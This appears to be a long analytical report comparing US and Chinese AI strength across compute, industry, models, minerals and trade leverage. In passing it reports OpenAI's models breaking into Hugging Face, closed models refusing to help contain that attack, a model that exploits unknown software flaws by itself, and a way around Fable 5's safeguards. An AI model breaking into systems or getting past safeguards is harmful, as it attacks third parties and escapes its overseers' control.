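The example of countries A and B gave equal weight to compute and industrial capacity. B would overtake A if industrial capacity had more than 58% of the weight under the geometric mean, or more than 73% under the average. AI could change these weights by taking over work that people do now.

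*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a rough weight of 0.7 in research, because about 70% of American spending on research and development goes on labour. If AI did the thinking, most of that weight would pass from people to the compute that runs the AI. However, the figure covers research of every kind, and AI laboratories probably already spend a larger share of their budgets on compute.

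Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out the shift in more detail. His model uses the CES formula, but the weights depend on α, the share of research tasks that AI can do:

R = [α^(1/σ)·X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, L is the number of human researchers, and X is the work that AI can do with the available compute, measured in researchers. The formula applies as long as there is enough compute for AI to do its tasks better than humans would.

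Suppose a laboratory's AI can do the work of ten times as many researchers as the laboratory employs, and σ is 0.5. If AI can do half of the tasks, people are the bottleneck, so doubling the researchers raises output by 83%, while doubling the compute raises it by only 5%. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, compute becomes the more valuable input, even with the same chips and staff. Doubling the researchers then raises output by 24%, and doubling the compute raises it by 44%.

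That would help the United States, with its large lead in compute, and reduce the value of having many engineers, though perhaps not the value of having the best ones. As long as some tasks still need people, progress depends on how well those people do them, and American laboratories employed most of the top 2% of AI researchers at the last full count.

#### Could the process speed itself up?

Better AI could do more research, which would produce still better AI. Tadepalli asks under what conditions this loop would keep accelerating with no extra chips or people, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. For that to happen, AI would have to take over new tasks fast enough and become efficient enough for the same chips to do more and more work. The rate of return on each kind of progress must be above 1 to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

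His central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52). The explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. Efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, and existing estimates of how fast it is improving differ by a factor of ten.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites higher estimates of the return to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed the work, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Those are large assumptions, and the paper reports mixed evidence on whether compute would limit progress.

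Tadepalli's model doesn't settle that question either, because it covers only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for their experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that AI researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data. If experiments are the bottleneck, AI progress might accelerate less, but a country's compute would still matter a great deal.

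Direct evidence on AI research is growing but incomplete. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* called the evidence mixed, partly because tests don't include the vague goals and slow feedback of real research. By October, according to Tadepalli, AI companies were reporting that AI had sped up their own research, but each used different statistics. The shift towards compute therefore seems to have begun, though nobody knows how far it will go.

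### What happens when AI runs the factories?

Physical production could shift the relative importance of the inputs in the opposite direction. *The Industrial Explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a feedback loop in which robots build the factories that make more robots. In the first of three stages, AI directs human workers. Robots then replace their labour, and much later, very small machines build things at the scale of molecules. Forethought expects this process to begin after AI has automated mental work, and to go more slowly.

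China's advantages would matter most in the early stages. The benefit of an AI that tells workers what to do next, or how to fix a machine, is limited by the number of workers and machines. China has about nine times as many factory workers as the United States. LessWrong (Curated & Popular), a podcast that presents the argument, puts the possible gain from this stage at a tenfold increase in physical output within a few years. China would also start the robot stage with more robots and more parts makers. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the race for industrial dominance.

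These arguments about what might happen have little direct evidence behind them. Davidson and Hadshar call their Forethought analysis a rough research note and say they are less confident in its methods and conclusions. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate that physical output in a fully automated economy would double about once a year, instead of once every few decades. This estimate assumes that AI and robots can already do all the work.

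IMD, a Swiss business school, gives reasons to expect slower change. Software can reach billions of people at little extra cost, while someone has to build, deliver and repair every robot. At around $20,000, a robot would cost about as much as a car, and cars took decades to become common. Some Chinese humanoids already cost far less but still do little paid work, so price isn't the only obstacle.

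Even if an industrial explosion happens, having more factories at the start may not decide who wins. If country B has three times country A's industrial capacity, and output doubles every year once AI can run production, A would need to start about 19 months before B to catch up. A six-month lead would raise A's capacity from 1 to only 1.4, less than half of B's 3. But if output doubled every month, the same lead would raise A's capacity from 1 to 64. Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to weeks or even days. Today's factories would then matter less than which country could automate production first, provided it had enough factories, materials and parts to get through the first few doublings.

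## Which country is behind when all the inputs are counted?

Which country is behind depends on how much weight each input gets. The United States leads on chips, cloud computing, models and apps taken together. China leads once raw materials, electricity, networks and devices count equally with those. If the United States can count its partners' industries as its own, it moves ahead again. Leading Chinese developers agree that they are behind in building the best models.

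### Why there is no ranking without weights

One country is clearly ahead of another if it is at least level on every input and ahead on at least one. No sensible way of weighting and adding up the inputs can reverse that result. This test can't rank two countries that each lead on at least one input.

The United States and China lead in different inputs, so which country is behind depends on how much weight each input gets. Someone who puts 90% of the weight on compute will find that China is behind, while someone who puts 90% on factories will find that the United States is. Both calculations can be correct. The two people disagree about what AI power is for, and better data on chips or robots won't settle that.

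A calculation can still show how much the weights must change to put a different country ahead. If a country leads only under extreme weights, its claim to lead is weak.

### Rhodium's eight layers

Goujon and colleagues at Rhodium score the United States, its partners and China on each of their eight layers, from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). For most products, the score is the share of world supply multiplied by four. The G7+ countries make all of the world's lithography machines, for a score of 4.0, and 83% of the tools that etch circuits, for a score of 3.3. They average the scores for ten kinds of tools to get one for chipmaking equipment. They then average that with the scores for chip materials, older chips, advanced chips and memory to get the semiconductor score.

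The last two rows of the table are not Rhodium's. They simply add up its scores, which gives every layer the same weight.

| Layer | United States | Partners in the G7+ | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials, magnets and batteries | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Networks | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
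| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Apps and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *Semiconductors, cloud, models and apps* | *9.2* | *2.9* | *5.0* |
| *All eight layers* | *10.5* | *6.7* | *13.9* |

The United States leads China by 9.2 to 5.0 on semiconductors, cloud, models and apps alone, but China leads by 13.9 to 10.5 on all eight layers. With US partners' scores added, the American side leads by 17.2 to 13.9.

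Moderately unequal weights are enough to change the leader. The United States passes China if those four layers get more than about 64% of the total weight, or about 1.8 times as much each as the other layers. Many people who work on AI would probably accept that weighting, since a country can import phones and batteries more easily than it can build a leading AI company.

The partners matter as much. The United States needs only about half of their 6.7 points to match China, but it has to be able to rely on those partners. Goujon and colleagues acknowledge that the G7+ countries, which include the whole European Union, don't all take the same approach to China. Even the full group trails China in raw materials, energy and devices. If each side is scored by its weakest layer, China leads the whole G7+ by 0.6 to 0.3.

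#### What the scores leave out

The American score for semiconductors is surprisingly low, at 0.7 against China's 0.6. Rhodium measures supply by factory location whenever it can, so the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia count for Taiwan. None of the score's five parts covers chip design, the part of the industry where American companies are strongest. If the United States got credit for all of its partners' semiconductor production, its total would rise to 13.0, still slightly below China's.

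China also scores higher on AI models, 2.7 to 2.5, although its best models are months behind. Rhodium's score combines measures of capability with downloads of open-weight models. Chinese developers had 41% of those downloads in 2025, and American developers had 31%. If the score is a plain average of the two components, the countries' capability scores must be almost equal, at about 3.8 each, and would barely reflect a lag of several months.

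The score for devices has little to do with AI. China gets 3.8 for drones, 2.9 for electric vehicles and 2.6 for smartphones, but only 1.3 for industrial robots, where the G7+ gets 2.5. All of these choices help China in a comparison of AI power, so its lead over the United States on the eight layers is probably overstated.

### Scorecards that put the United States ahead

Other scorecards mostly favor the United States, partly because they give little or no weight to what China does best. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) gives the United States 68.1 points out of 100 and China 59.4. Neither electricity nor manufacturing is among the seven dimensions of its index.

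| Dimension | Maximum points | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 20 | 11.3 | 10.3 |
| Industry and economy | 20 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| Technical performance | 15 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| Education and talent | 15 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| AI for science | 10 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Policy and governance | 10 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Social impact | 10 | 4.1 | 7.0 |

Policy and governance accounts for 3.6 points of the gap, about 40% of it, despite having only a tenth of the weight. Li and Yin credit the United States with more mature rules and a rapid increase in AI lawmaking. More laws don't obviously make a country stronger in AI, and many American developers would say they make it weaker. Without the policy dimension, the gap shrinks from nearly 9 points to just under 6.

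China leads only in social impact, where Li and Yin point to mobile payments, smart cities and its many industrial robots. Social impact would need about 31% of the weight, instead of 10%, to put China ahead overall. The American lead on this index is therefore fairly robust to changes in the weights, but the index covers only what Li and Yin chose to measure.

The consulting firm BCG (2026) compares countries on 19 indicators, grouped into capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and compute. The country with the highest value on an indicator usually scores 1, and the others score in proportion. For example, the largest American technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and the largest Chinese ones invested $63 billion, so China would score about 0.16 on that indicator. BCG finds the United States ahead, mainly because of capital and talent.

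BCG also says China has been closing the gap in compute, but that finding depends on how BCG measures compute. One of its two indicators is the capacity of all data centres, including those that do no AI work. China has 31 gigawatts and the United States more than 50, which gives China a score of about 0.6. In a footnote, BCG cites an estimate that the United States has eight times as much AI computing power as China. On that measure, China would score about 0.13.

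BCG measures energy by the price of industrial electricity and the wait to connect a new data centre. These are sensible measures of what holds back a developer, but China gets no direct credit for the amount of power it has. None of the 19 indicators covers robots or factories.

JPMorganChase relies on its analysts' judgement and gives no weights. It concludes that the United States has a meaningful overall lead, but one that is more fragile than people usually think, because China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse. HFS Research (2026) concludes instead that the advantage clearly favors China. It assumes that the winner will be whichever country builds the AI infrastructure that billions of people use, even if the other reaches AGI first, so a lead in frontier models counts for little in its assessment.

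### Does the best model decide?

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the intelligence of a country's models matters most, which would put China behind. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, describes four fronts of competition: the intelligence of a country's models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and the country's ability to stay stable while AI changes its economy. It ranks intelligence first because better models also attract more users at home and abroad. It adds that a government could use a new military or hacking capability within weeks.

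Anthropic also expects a lead to reinforce itself. A company with more compute can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its better models then help build the next ones. Those models could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials. In this view, talent, data and algorithms are of little use to a country without enough compute. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped chip smuggling, the use of American chips in foreign data centres and unauthorised distillation.

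Hacking is the best example of why a few months might matter. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. A country with such a model can find weaknesses in its rival's systems that the rival doesn't know about and so can't repair. Goujon and colleagues report that Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, calls this "one-way transparency".

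The value of a lead depends on what a country can do with it before the other catches up. If China has a similar model six months later, it can start repairing the same flaws, and the United States keeps only the advantage it gained in the meantime. That could be a great deal if it stole secrets or used the time to build a much better model, but it could also be very little. A two-year lead would give the United States far more time to act, which is why so much of Anthropic's argument depends on lengthening the lead.

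A weaker model can also be more useful than a leading one if nobody can withhold it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face first asked leading closed models for help, but their safeguards made them refuse. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to contain the attack, as Goujon and colleagues describe.

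Anthropic concedes that even if China's models were slightly less intelligent, China could gain advantages that outweigh the gap by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply abroad. One of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 describes this outcome, with Chinese models only a few months behind and the balance of power shifting towards China. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, since they would weaken its Chinese competitors. Other estimates strongly support its claim that the United States has a large lead in compute, but its claim that this lead will decide the contest is a forecast.

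### Does wider use decide?

If AI makes a country powerful mainly by spreading through its economy, the United States could be behind despite having the best models. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning they are useful in almost every industry. Ding argues that such technologies change the balance of power by spreading through economies over decades. The country that invents one may therefore gain less than a country that trains enough ordinary engineers to use it.

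Edelman makes a similar argument on the Brookings podcast, saying that power lies in the spread of AI. A model with perfect test scores does little for a country if it stays in a laboratory or costs too much for most companies. He says that some American companies are uneasy about Chinese open models but use them anyway, because they cost about 5% as much as American ones and the tasks aren't very hard. He also compares AI to 5G mobile networks, which the United States built widely but ended up worrying about because it depended on equipment made elsewhere.

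There is some evidence that China is ahead in AI use. BCG cites a projection that China, which has about 17% of the world's people, would process over half of the world's tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in the second quarter of 2026. More than 85% of people in China say that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with less than 45% in the United States.

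The token figure probably overstates China's lead, though. With only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, China can process that many tokens only if most of them come from small models that need little compute per token. The figure also counts a token from a simple chatbot the same as one from an agent designing a drug. And the surveys of companies and workers described earlier don't show that China uses AI more.

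Wider use of AI also needs compute. Goujon and colleagues point out that phones and machines can run small models themselves, but agents that work through long, open-ended tasks need large data centres. The chip shortage that holds back Chinese developers will therefore slow Beijing's plan to put AI everywhere. The shortage should matter less for robots and cars that carry their own chips, and those are the products China makes best.

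Ding doesn't conclude that China is ahead either. He has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, and that people who judge it by its inventions overestimate its power. So even if the contest depends on how widely each country uses AI, the United States isn't necessarily behind. That would depend on whether China's AI Plus plan succeeds where some of its earlier efforts to spread technology fell short.

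#### A change of mind about the long run

The writer Dan Wang used to think that China was better placed to win in the long run. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, he explains that China seemed to need only compute. It would have to make enough good chips or persuade Washington to sell them, but it seemed to have almost every other advantage, including more electric power, more researchers and a better plan for using AI across the economy.

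Wang has changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the gap in compute keeps growing. He expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the best American ones. He also thinks a weak economy and fear of the Communist Party hold back Chinese entrepreneurs. Others still expect China to gain ground over time. Chow (2026), in *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’*, reports that a University of Hong Kong academic thinks China's strengths in energy and industrial use could erode the American lead.

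The two views are the same on China's strengths but differ on how long the compute shortage will last. That is easier to check than how much weight each input should get. If Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory grew much faster than current forecasts, for example, Wang's earlier view would look more plausible again.

### Are they in the same race?

The two countries may be pursuing different things, in which case neither is behind overall. Chan makes this argument on the Brookings podcast, where he calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is enthusiastic about AI but less focused on artificial general intelligence. He separates virtual AI from physical AI. He expects American companies to stay ahead in models, agents and business software, because they spend far more on research and already have customers who pay for software. He expects China to innovate faster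 in robots, autonomous vehicles and drones.

Different goals explain much of what the two countries do. It makes little sense to call China a failure for not building the largest models if it mainly wants better factories, or to call the United States a failure for having few humanoid robots if its companies make their money from software.

But the races partly overlap. A Chinese robot company and a Chinese chatbot company may need the same scarce chips to train their models. The two countries also compete directly in hacking and military power, where one side's gain can be the other's loss. Chan himself says it would be bad for the United States if China got a model like Mythos first and could test it on American defences.

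The two governments' goals are also becoming more alike. Goujon and colleagues think Mythos has made Beijing more interested in the frontier, after a period when "good enough" open models seemed to suit it. Washington has begun a programme to spread AI by exporting American chips, models and software as a package. Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but it still sees one continuing contest over both models and their use.

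The idea of separate races therefore fits business software and delivery robots, where each country can do well without the other doing badly, but it fits cyberattacks poorly. China is behind in hacking, based on the evidence from 2026.

### How each side rates itself

American officials, including Trump and Bessent, generally say the United States is well ahead. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum instead warns that the country "cannot lose" what he calls an arms race. Edelman thinks American talk of a race is partly a way to justify policies after the fact.

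American developers tend to stress how easily the lead could disappear. Anthropic says that American models are at least several months ahead and that 2026 may be the year the United States pulls well ahead, but it also warns that China could catch up by 2028 if Washington doesn't tighten its controls. Nvidia's chief executive, who would like to sell more chips to China, predicted that China would win.

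China's official plans treat AI leadership as a goal the country hasn't reached yet. According to JPMorganChase, a 2017 government plan called for China to catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In a July 2026 report on a Shanghai government website, 刘 says the contest is close but that the United States has systematic advantages in data centres, cloud platforms, models, chips and venture capital. 刘 also cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index against underestimating Chinese state investment.

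Executives at the Chinese developers Alibaba and Zhipu said in early 2026 that they were behind American companies and that a lack of compute was a major reason. Goujon and colleagues describe a more detailed account that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly gave investors in May. He said the largest American models had 800 billion active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to process each piece of text. Chinese developers, he said, were stuck at tens of billions and were far from able to train models as large as the American ones.

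Liang thinks China's shortage of compute also causes its other weaknesses. Researchers with fewer chips run fewer experiments, so they have fewer chances to learn, and the best researchers move to laboratories with more chips. Weaker models then lead to weaker apps. If he is right, treating compute, talent, models and apps as separate American leads counts the same advantage several times.

These speakers all have something to gain. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, and it suspects that Chinese officials who call the controls useless are trying to get Washington to drop them. Liang was talking to investors, who might pay for more chips. But his remarks also suggest that the controls are working, and a company hurt by them would not want Washington to hear that. His account of China's position is therefore more believable than most.

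## Which of these leads can be sold or withheld?

The United States can sell or withhold AI chips, rented compute and access to closed models. China can do the same with refined minerals, magnets and data-centre equipment. Electricity and engineers are much harder to trade, and nobody can take back the weights of a published model. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea share much of the American leverage over chips.

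### Deliver, refuse, stop

A government can use a lead in a bargain only if it can both supply the input to the other country and withhold it. If it can't withhold the input, the other country has no reason to give anything in return. Being able to stop supply later also helps, because the other country might break its promises once it has what it wanted.

Whether a government can gain leverage by withholding an input depends partly on how long the input lasts. An AI chip works for years after delivery, while a magnet factory needs more metal every month. The metal supplier keeps its leverage until the factory finds another source, but the chip supplier can only refuse the next order. Refusing it still matters, because chip sales are growing so fast that an old shipment soon becomes a small part of what a developer needs.

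| Input | Can the seller deliver it? | Can its government refuse? | Can it stop supply later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, sold | Yes | Yes, apart from smuggling | New shipments only |
| AI chips, rented remotely | Yes | Yes, if it knows who the customer is | Yes |
| Closed models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Only before publication | No |
| Capital | Yes | Yes, and so can the receiving government | Mostly new money only |
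| Electricity | Only through equipment or data-centre sites | Yes | For a site, but not for equipment |
| Robots | Yes | Yes, and so can the buyer's government | New robots, parts and updates |
| Engineers | Only those who want to move | Partly | Rarely |
| Refined minerals and magnets | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the buyer's stocks run out |

### Chips, models and money

Access to rented chips is easier to withdraw than access to sold ones, because the cloud company keeps the hardware and can close the account. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that Washington might have left cloud access unregulated for a strategic reason, so that it could see what Chinese technology companies were doing and keep the option of cutting them off. The November 2026 rule has since cut off much of that access. Carnegie also pointed out that the Bureau of Industry and Security regulates exports, which gave it few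 ways to stop Chinese companies from renting chips located in the United States.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates that the United States would have 12 times as much compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, instead of six times, if Washington strictly enforced its limits on rental, stopped smuggling and withdrew its licences for the H200. These measures would roughly halve the compute available to Chinese firms. In Rhodium's other scenario, Washington lets Chinese firms rent compute through large American cloud companies, and the US lead shrinks from seven times in 2027 to between three and five times by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip production goes.

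A company that sells access to a closed model can later withdraw that access. Goujon and colleagues describe how Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 model for all users days after launch, when the discovery of a way around its safeguards led to an export-control shutdown. The shutdown showed that the United States could cut off access very quickly, but it also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models that nobody can switch off.

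Beijing cannot withhold the Chinese open-weight models that American companies already run. It could stop its developers from publishing new ones, and Washington could restrict the use of Chinese models in the United States. When the Trump administration considered such restrictions in July 2026, nearly 300 American companies objected, according to *US wants to beat China in AI* (2026), a summary of Washington Post reporting.

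Either the sending or the receiving country can block capital. CFIUS, a US government committee, reviews foreign purchases of American companies. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) explains that the committee has looked increasingly at personal data. It made the Chinese owners of the dating app Grindr sell, and it investigated TikTok because Beijing might have been able to demand users' data. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have also restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on AI, advanced chips or quantum computing. But both sides lack other inputs more than money. Chinese developers can't legally spend it on the best chips, and American developers already have far more of it than Chinese ones do.

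### Power, robots and people

No power cable crosses the Pacific, so China would have to sell its advantage in electricity as equipment. It makes transformers, which American developers are short of, and batteries, which can help a data centre get through the hours when the grid is busiest. China could refuse to send more of this equipment, but it couldn't take back what it had already delivered.

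American companies could also put their chips where the power is and send the results home by cable. If the site were in China, the Chinese government could cut off the electricity or seize the hardware. Since the chips cost far more than the power, the American company would have much more to lose than its host. The US government would also have to allow the chips into China.

Robots are easy to ship, and their parts may give China more leverage than the finished machines. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that the materials for Tesla's Optimus 2 humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $132,000 without them, according to *US wants to beat China in AI*. Withholding the parts would therefore nearly triple the cost of materials. But the buyer's government may refuse the goods before China withholds them. The US government began restricting the Chinese telecoms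 companies Huawei and ZTE in 2018, partly because it feared that the Chinese government could use their equipment to reach sensitive data. A robot with cameras and an internet connection raises the same concern.

A government can withhold engineers by refusing visas to foreigners or restricting its own citizens' travel, but supplying them is harder because engineers choose where to work. For example, Beijing couldn't promise Washington a thousand good AI researchers, and Washington couldn't send home Chinese researchers who want to stay. At most, the two governments could agree to make visas easier to get.

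### China's strongest chokepoint

China's best bargaining asset is its control of minerals that other countries' factories need constantly. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals, and since 2020 it has accounted for about 90% of the growth in world supply of cobalt, graphite and rare earths, according to Goujon and colleagues. China also buys more than half of the world's copper, lithium and nickel, among other minerals, so a new refinery elsewhere would be far from most of its potential customers, which makes investors less willing to build one.

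Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are hard to separate from one another. The most important ones here go into neodymium-iron-boron magnets, which are very strong for their size. These magnets are used in the motors of electric cars and humanoid robots, and in chipmaking tools. Nearly all the magnets contain a little dysprosium or terbium, and China refines almost the entire world supply of both metals. Beijing can therefore disrupt magnet production abroad by withholding just these two metals, as its 2025 export controls threatened to do.

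Gallium and germanium are more relevant to data centres. Manufacturers use gallium in lasers and power chips, and germanium in the cores of optical fibre. A single rack of AI chips can need dozens of times as much fibre as an ordinary server rack. China produces about 79% of the world's germanium and nearly all of its newly refined gallium. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need a licence for either metal. CSIS's *Beyond Rare Earths* notes that many people saw this as retaliation for American, Japanese and Dutch controls on chips and chipmaking tools.

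Ruberry (2026) writes in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China supplies just over 5% of the equipment and materials American chipmakers buy, though it has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. A chip factory can't replace a missing gas with more of another, so the lower figure is a poor measure of how much damage a cutoff could do.

AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) estimates that specialty gases and chemicals worth about $5 billion a year support a chip industry worth $1 trillion. A supplier that withholds them can therefore do great harm while giving up little revenue. A one-year reserve would cost only about 0.5% of the chip industry's sales, although some gases may not store well. AEI considers American self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends reserves and approved second suppliers instead.

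#### How long would replacement take?

A rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop on average, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Goujon and colleagues cite. At that pace, a project that began today would open in late 2034. Goujon and colleagues expect China to keep substantial leverage until at least the end of the decade, even if efforts to find other sources go very well.

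Other materials could take less time. Germanium is a by-product of zinc, and companies in the United States, Canada and Belgium already produce a little. Goujon and colleagues think the large cloud companies could support more production by promising to buy it, with a guaranteed minimum price in case China floods the market.

Chipmakers also have to test a new supplier's material before using it in production. *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for this step for tungsten hexafluoride, a gas that chipmakers use to lay down metal. The gas was still available in July 2026, but China's controls on tungsten had helped push up prices. If supply were cut off, a factory with six months of stock and no approved alternative would face a gap of at least a year.

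#### What happened in 2010

In 2010, China tried to use rare earths as leverage by cutting sales to Japan during a naval standoff. CFR's *Does China Have a Rare Earth Weapon?* describes a study by the political scientist Eugene Gholz, who found that the leverage was short-lived and hard to use, even though rare earths had looked to him like a nearly perfect source of it. China's advantages in the market were already shrinking at the time of the standoff.

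Gholz and Hughes (2021), in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, treat the embargo as a best case for effective sanctions, but still find that market adjustments limited the cost to Japan. Buyers may turn to other sellers, use less of the material or redesign their products. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that restricting supply can even backfire, because foreign manufacturers that lose access to a material may develop better technology, and the gain can outweigh the harm from the shortage.

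The 2010 episode is weaker evidence about a cutoff today. Supply has become more concentrated in China in recent years, and robots and data centres have added to demand. Beijing also has better legal tools, including a 2020 export control law that covers companies outside China. The market would probably still adjust, but several years of shortage could do a lot of damage while AI is advancing this quickly.

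### American data centres with Chinese parts

American operators of very large data centres imported about $45 billion of AI-related goods from China in 2025, including computer hardware, power equipment and cooling systems, according to *US wants to beat China in AI*. That is roughly a tenth of what five large technology companies spent on capital projects that year. These imports had fallen from $55 billion in 2023, as Taiwan and Vietnam took a larger share. Most of these goods give China less leverage than rare earths do, because buyers are already finding alternatives.

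Optical transceivers turn a chip's electrical signals into light for transmission through fibre. Zhongji InnoLight, a Chinese company that makes them, gets nearly 60% of its business from American customers, including Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia. A ban on exports would delay American data centres and could ruin the company. In June 2026, the Pentagon put InnoLight on its list of companies with links to the Chinese military.

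Older kinds of chips may become a more serious dependence. They manage power and sensors in almost every electronic device, and China is rapidly adding capacity to make them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) warns that Chinese overproduction could drive other manufacturers out of business and leave the world reliant on those in China.

### Weaponized interdependence

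The best-known theory of this kind of leverage comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). Older theories traced leverage to the size of a country's market or to how much one country depended on another. Farrell and Newman looked at whole networks, and argued that trade, finance and communication tend to concentrate in a few hubs. Companies join the hub that others already use because it is cheaper or more useful, and each one that joins makes it harder for the next to go elsewhere.

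SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, is their main example. About 500 firms used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted faster payments, but they also created a hub that governments could exploit in two ways. A government can collect the information that passes through the hub, which is called the "panopticon effect" after a prison design that lets one guard watch every inmate. It can also cut an opponent off from the hub, which is called the "chokepoint effect".

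To collect information through a network's hub or cut other countries off from it, a government needs legal or physical authority over the hub, and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority. If several countries control the hubs, they may have to act together. The United States and its allies could use SWIFT for both purposes as long as they agreed. On the internet, Washington could collect information from American companies but had no institutions for cutting other countries off.

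The theory fits parts of the AI industry well. Advanced chipmaking depends on a few companies that are very hard to replace, and cloud companies can observe their Chinese customers and shut them out. China's mineral export licences may also give its government information, since exporters usually have to tell it who will use the goods and for what. But Farrell and Newman tested their theory only on finance and the internet, and it excludes ordinary commodities with many suppliers. Refined rare earths are a borderline case because they are a commodity, but almost all of the supply comes from one country.

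#### Does it work?

Political scientist Daniel Drezner, who edited a book on weaponized interdependence, accepts that it is real but thinks people apply the label far too widely. In his view, controlling a hub makes governments more likely to attempt coercion but doesn't guarantee that it will succeed. Coercion can also do more damage than a government intends, as when American measures nearly bankrupted the Chinese company ZTE and the Russian aluminium producer Rusal.

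Drezner, in *The Dangers of Misunderstanding Economic Interdependence*, finds that economic coercion has rarely succeeded, especially against great powers. Joint American and European sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. When Washington left the agreement and restored sanctions by itself, Iran's official reserves fell from $122.5 billion in 2018 to $4 billion in 2020, but Iran expanded its nuclear programme instead of making concessions.

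Drezner's closest parallel to the chip controls is the American decision in 1999 to stop China from launching US-made satellites. China bought satellites from France, Russia, Britain and Ukraine instead, and the American share of satellite exports fell from 73% to 25% within six years. He expected the broad chip controls of 2022 to run into difficulty too, although he noted that more allies supported them. He also worries that fear of dependence can be self-fulfilling, because it leads governments to cut the trade that gives them a reason to avoid war.

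Much of this disagreement comes from two different ideas of success. A government may withhold an input to slow its rival down, or threaten to withhold it to get something in return. The chip controls have done fairly well at slowing China down, since it is still far behind in compute. Drezner's examples are mostly about winning concessions, which is also what matters for a trade. A threat works only if the other country believes the restriction will end when it complies, and China may doubt this about controls that are meant to preserve an American lead.

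### Who would lose more if chips stopped moving?

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Its researcher Daniel Carey traced chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and modelled the effects of a shock to Taiwan and of decoupling.

The tables are useful because many chips reach an industry inside other products. Suppose carmakers buy $2 of chips and $20 of electronics for every $100 of cars they sell. If chips make up a quarter of the electronics' value, the cars depend on $7 of chips in total. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026) applies a similar method to whole economies, using a table from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The paper treats each industry in each country as a point in a network and follows a disruption from suppliers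 to their customers. China makes so many of the world's electronics and machines that a high exposure isn't surprising.

Estimates of the cost of a war over Taiwan give a similar ratio. In Bloomberg's models, GDP falls by 8.9% to 16.7% in China and 3.3% to 6.7% in the United States, depending on the scenario, according to Invezz's *A $10-trillion reckoning* (2026). China's loss would be about two and a half times as large at either end of the range. This is only a rough check, because a war would also disrupt shipping, finance and other trade.

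The United States might not easily withstand a cutoff, even with a ratio of 2.7. A later Bloomberg analysis, carried by Insurance Journal (2026), puts the worldwide cost of a US-China war over Taiwan at $10.6 trillion in the first year. Input-output tables also measure chips by their price, but a missing one-dollar part can stop production of an expensive machine.

Epoch's figure covers the whole economy. For AI alone, the United States may be more exposed than China if Taiwan stops producing chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there, while Huawei now gets its AI chips from SMIC in mainland China. American developers would keep their much larger stock of chips but lose most of their new supply.

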